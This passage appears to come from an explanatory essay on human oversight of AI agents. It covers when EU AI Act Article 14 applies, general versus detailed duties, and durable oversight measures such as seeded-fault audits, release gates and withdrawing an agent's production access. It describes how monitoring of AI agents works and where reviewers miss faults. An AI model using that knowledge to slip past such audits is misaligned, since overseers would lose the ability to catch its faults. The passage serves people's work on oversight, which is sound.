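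Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems on the market or in use before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. An ordinary coding agent would not usually count as high-risk.

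These duties concern what overseers are able to do, but they don't set a minimum share of faults that overseers must catch. A company could give its reviewers a stop button, training on automation bias and clear explanations, and still not know how many faults the reviewers miss. General duties have an advantage when technology changes quickly. Rasmussen noted in 1997 that regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules, which was one reason US law moved toward general duties that leave the details to companies.

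### Measures that last

Rasmussen's warning about safety campaigns applies to most of these measures, which work only while someone keeps up the pressure. An audit takes staff time every week, and in a good month it finds nothing. Mitchell and colleagues observe that breaks, rotation, separate roles, seeded faults and audits do not rely on the overseer's judgement in the moment, so they keep working when that judgement declines. But a manager has to keep funding them, and that manager sees the same reassuring record as everyone else.

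Some measures need less upkeep than others. Once a company has built a training process that ignores users' approvals, someone has to do extra work to add those approvals back into training. The company can make audits somewhat more durable in the same way by having its release software block a new version until auditors have completed the required number of audits. Managers can still waive the requirement, but others can see that they decided to, whereas without the block an audit can be forgotten and leave no record.

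Rasmussen thought it better to make the boundary visible than to urge people to stay away from it. "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel," he wrote. A team that knows it catches 40% of seeded faults can withdraw the agent's access to the production database until that rate improves, which is more useful than resolving to be careful.
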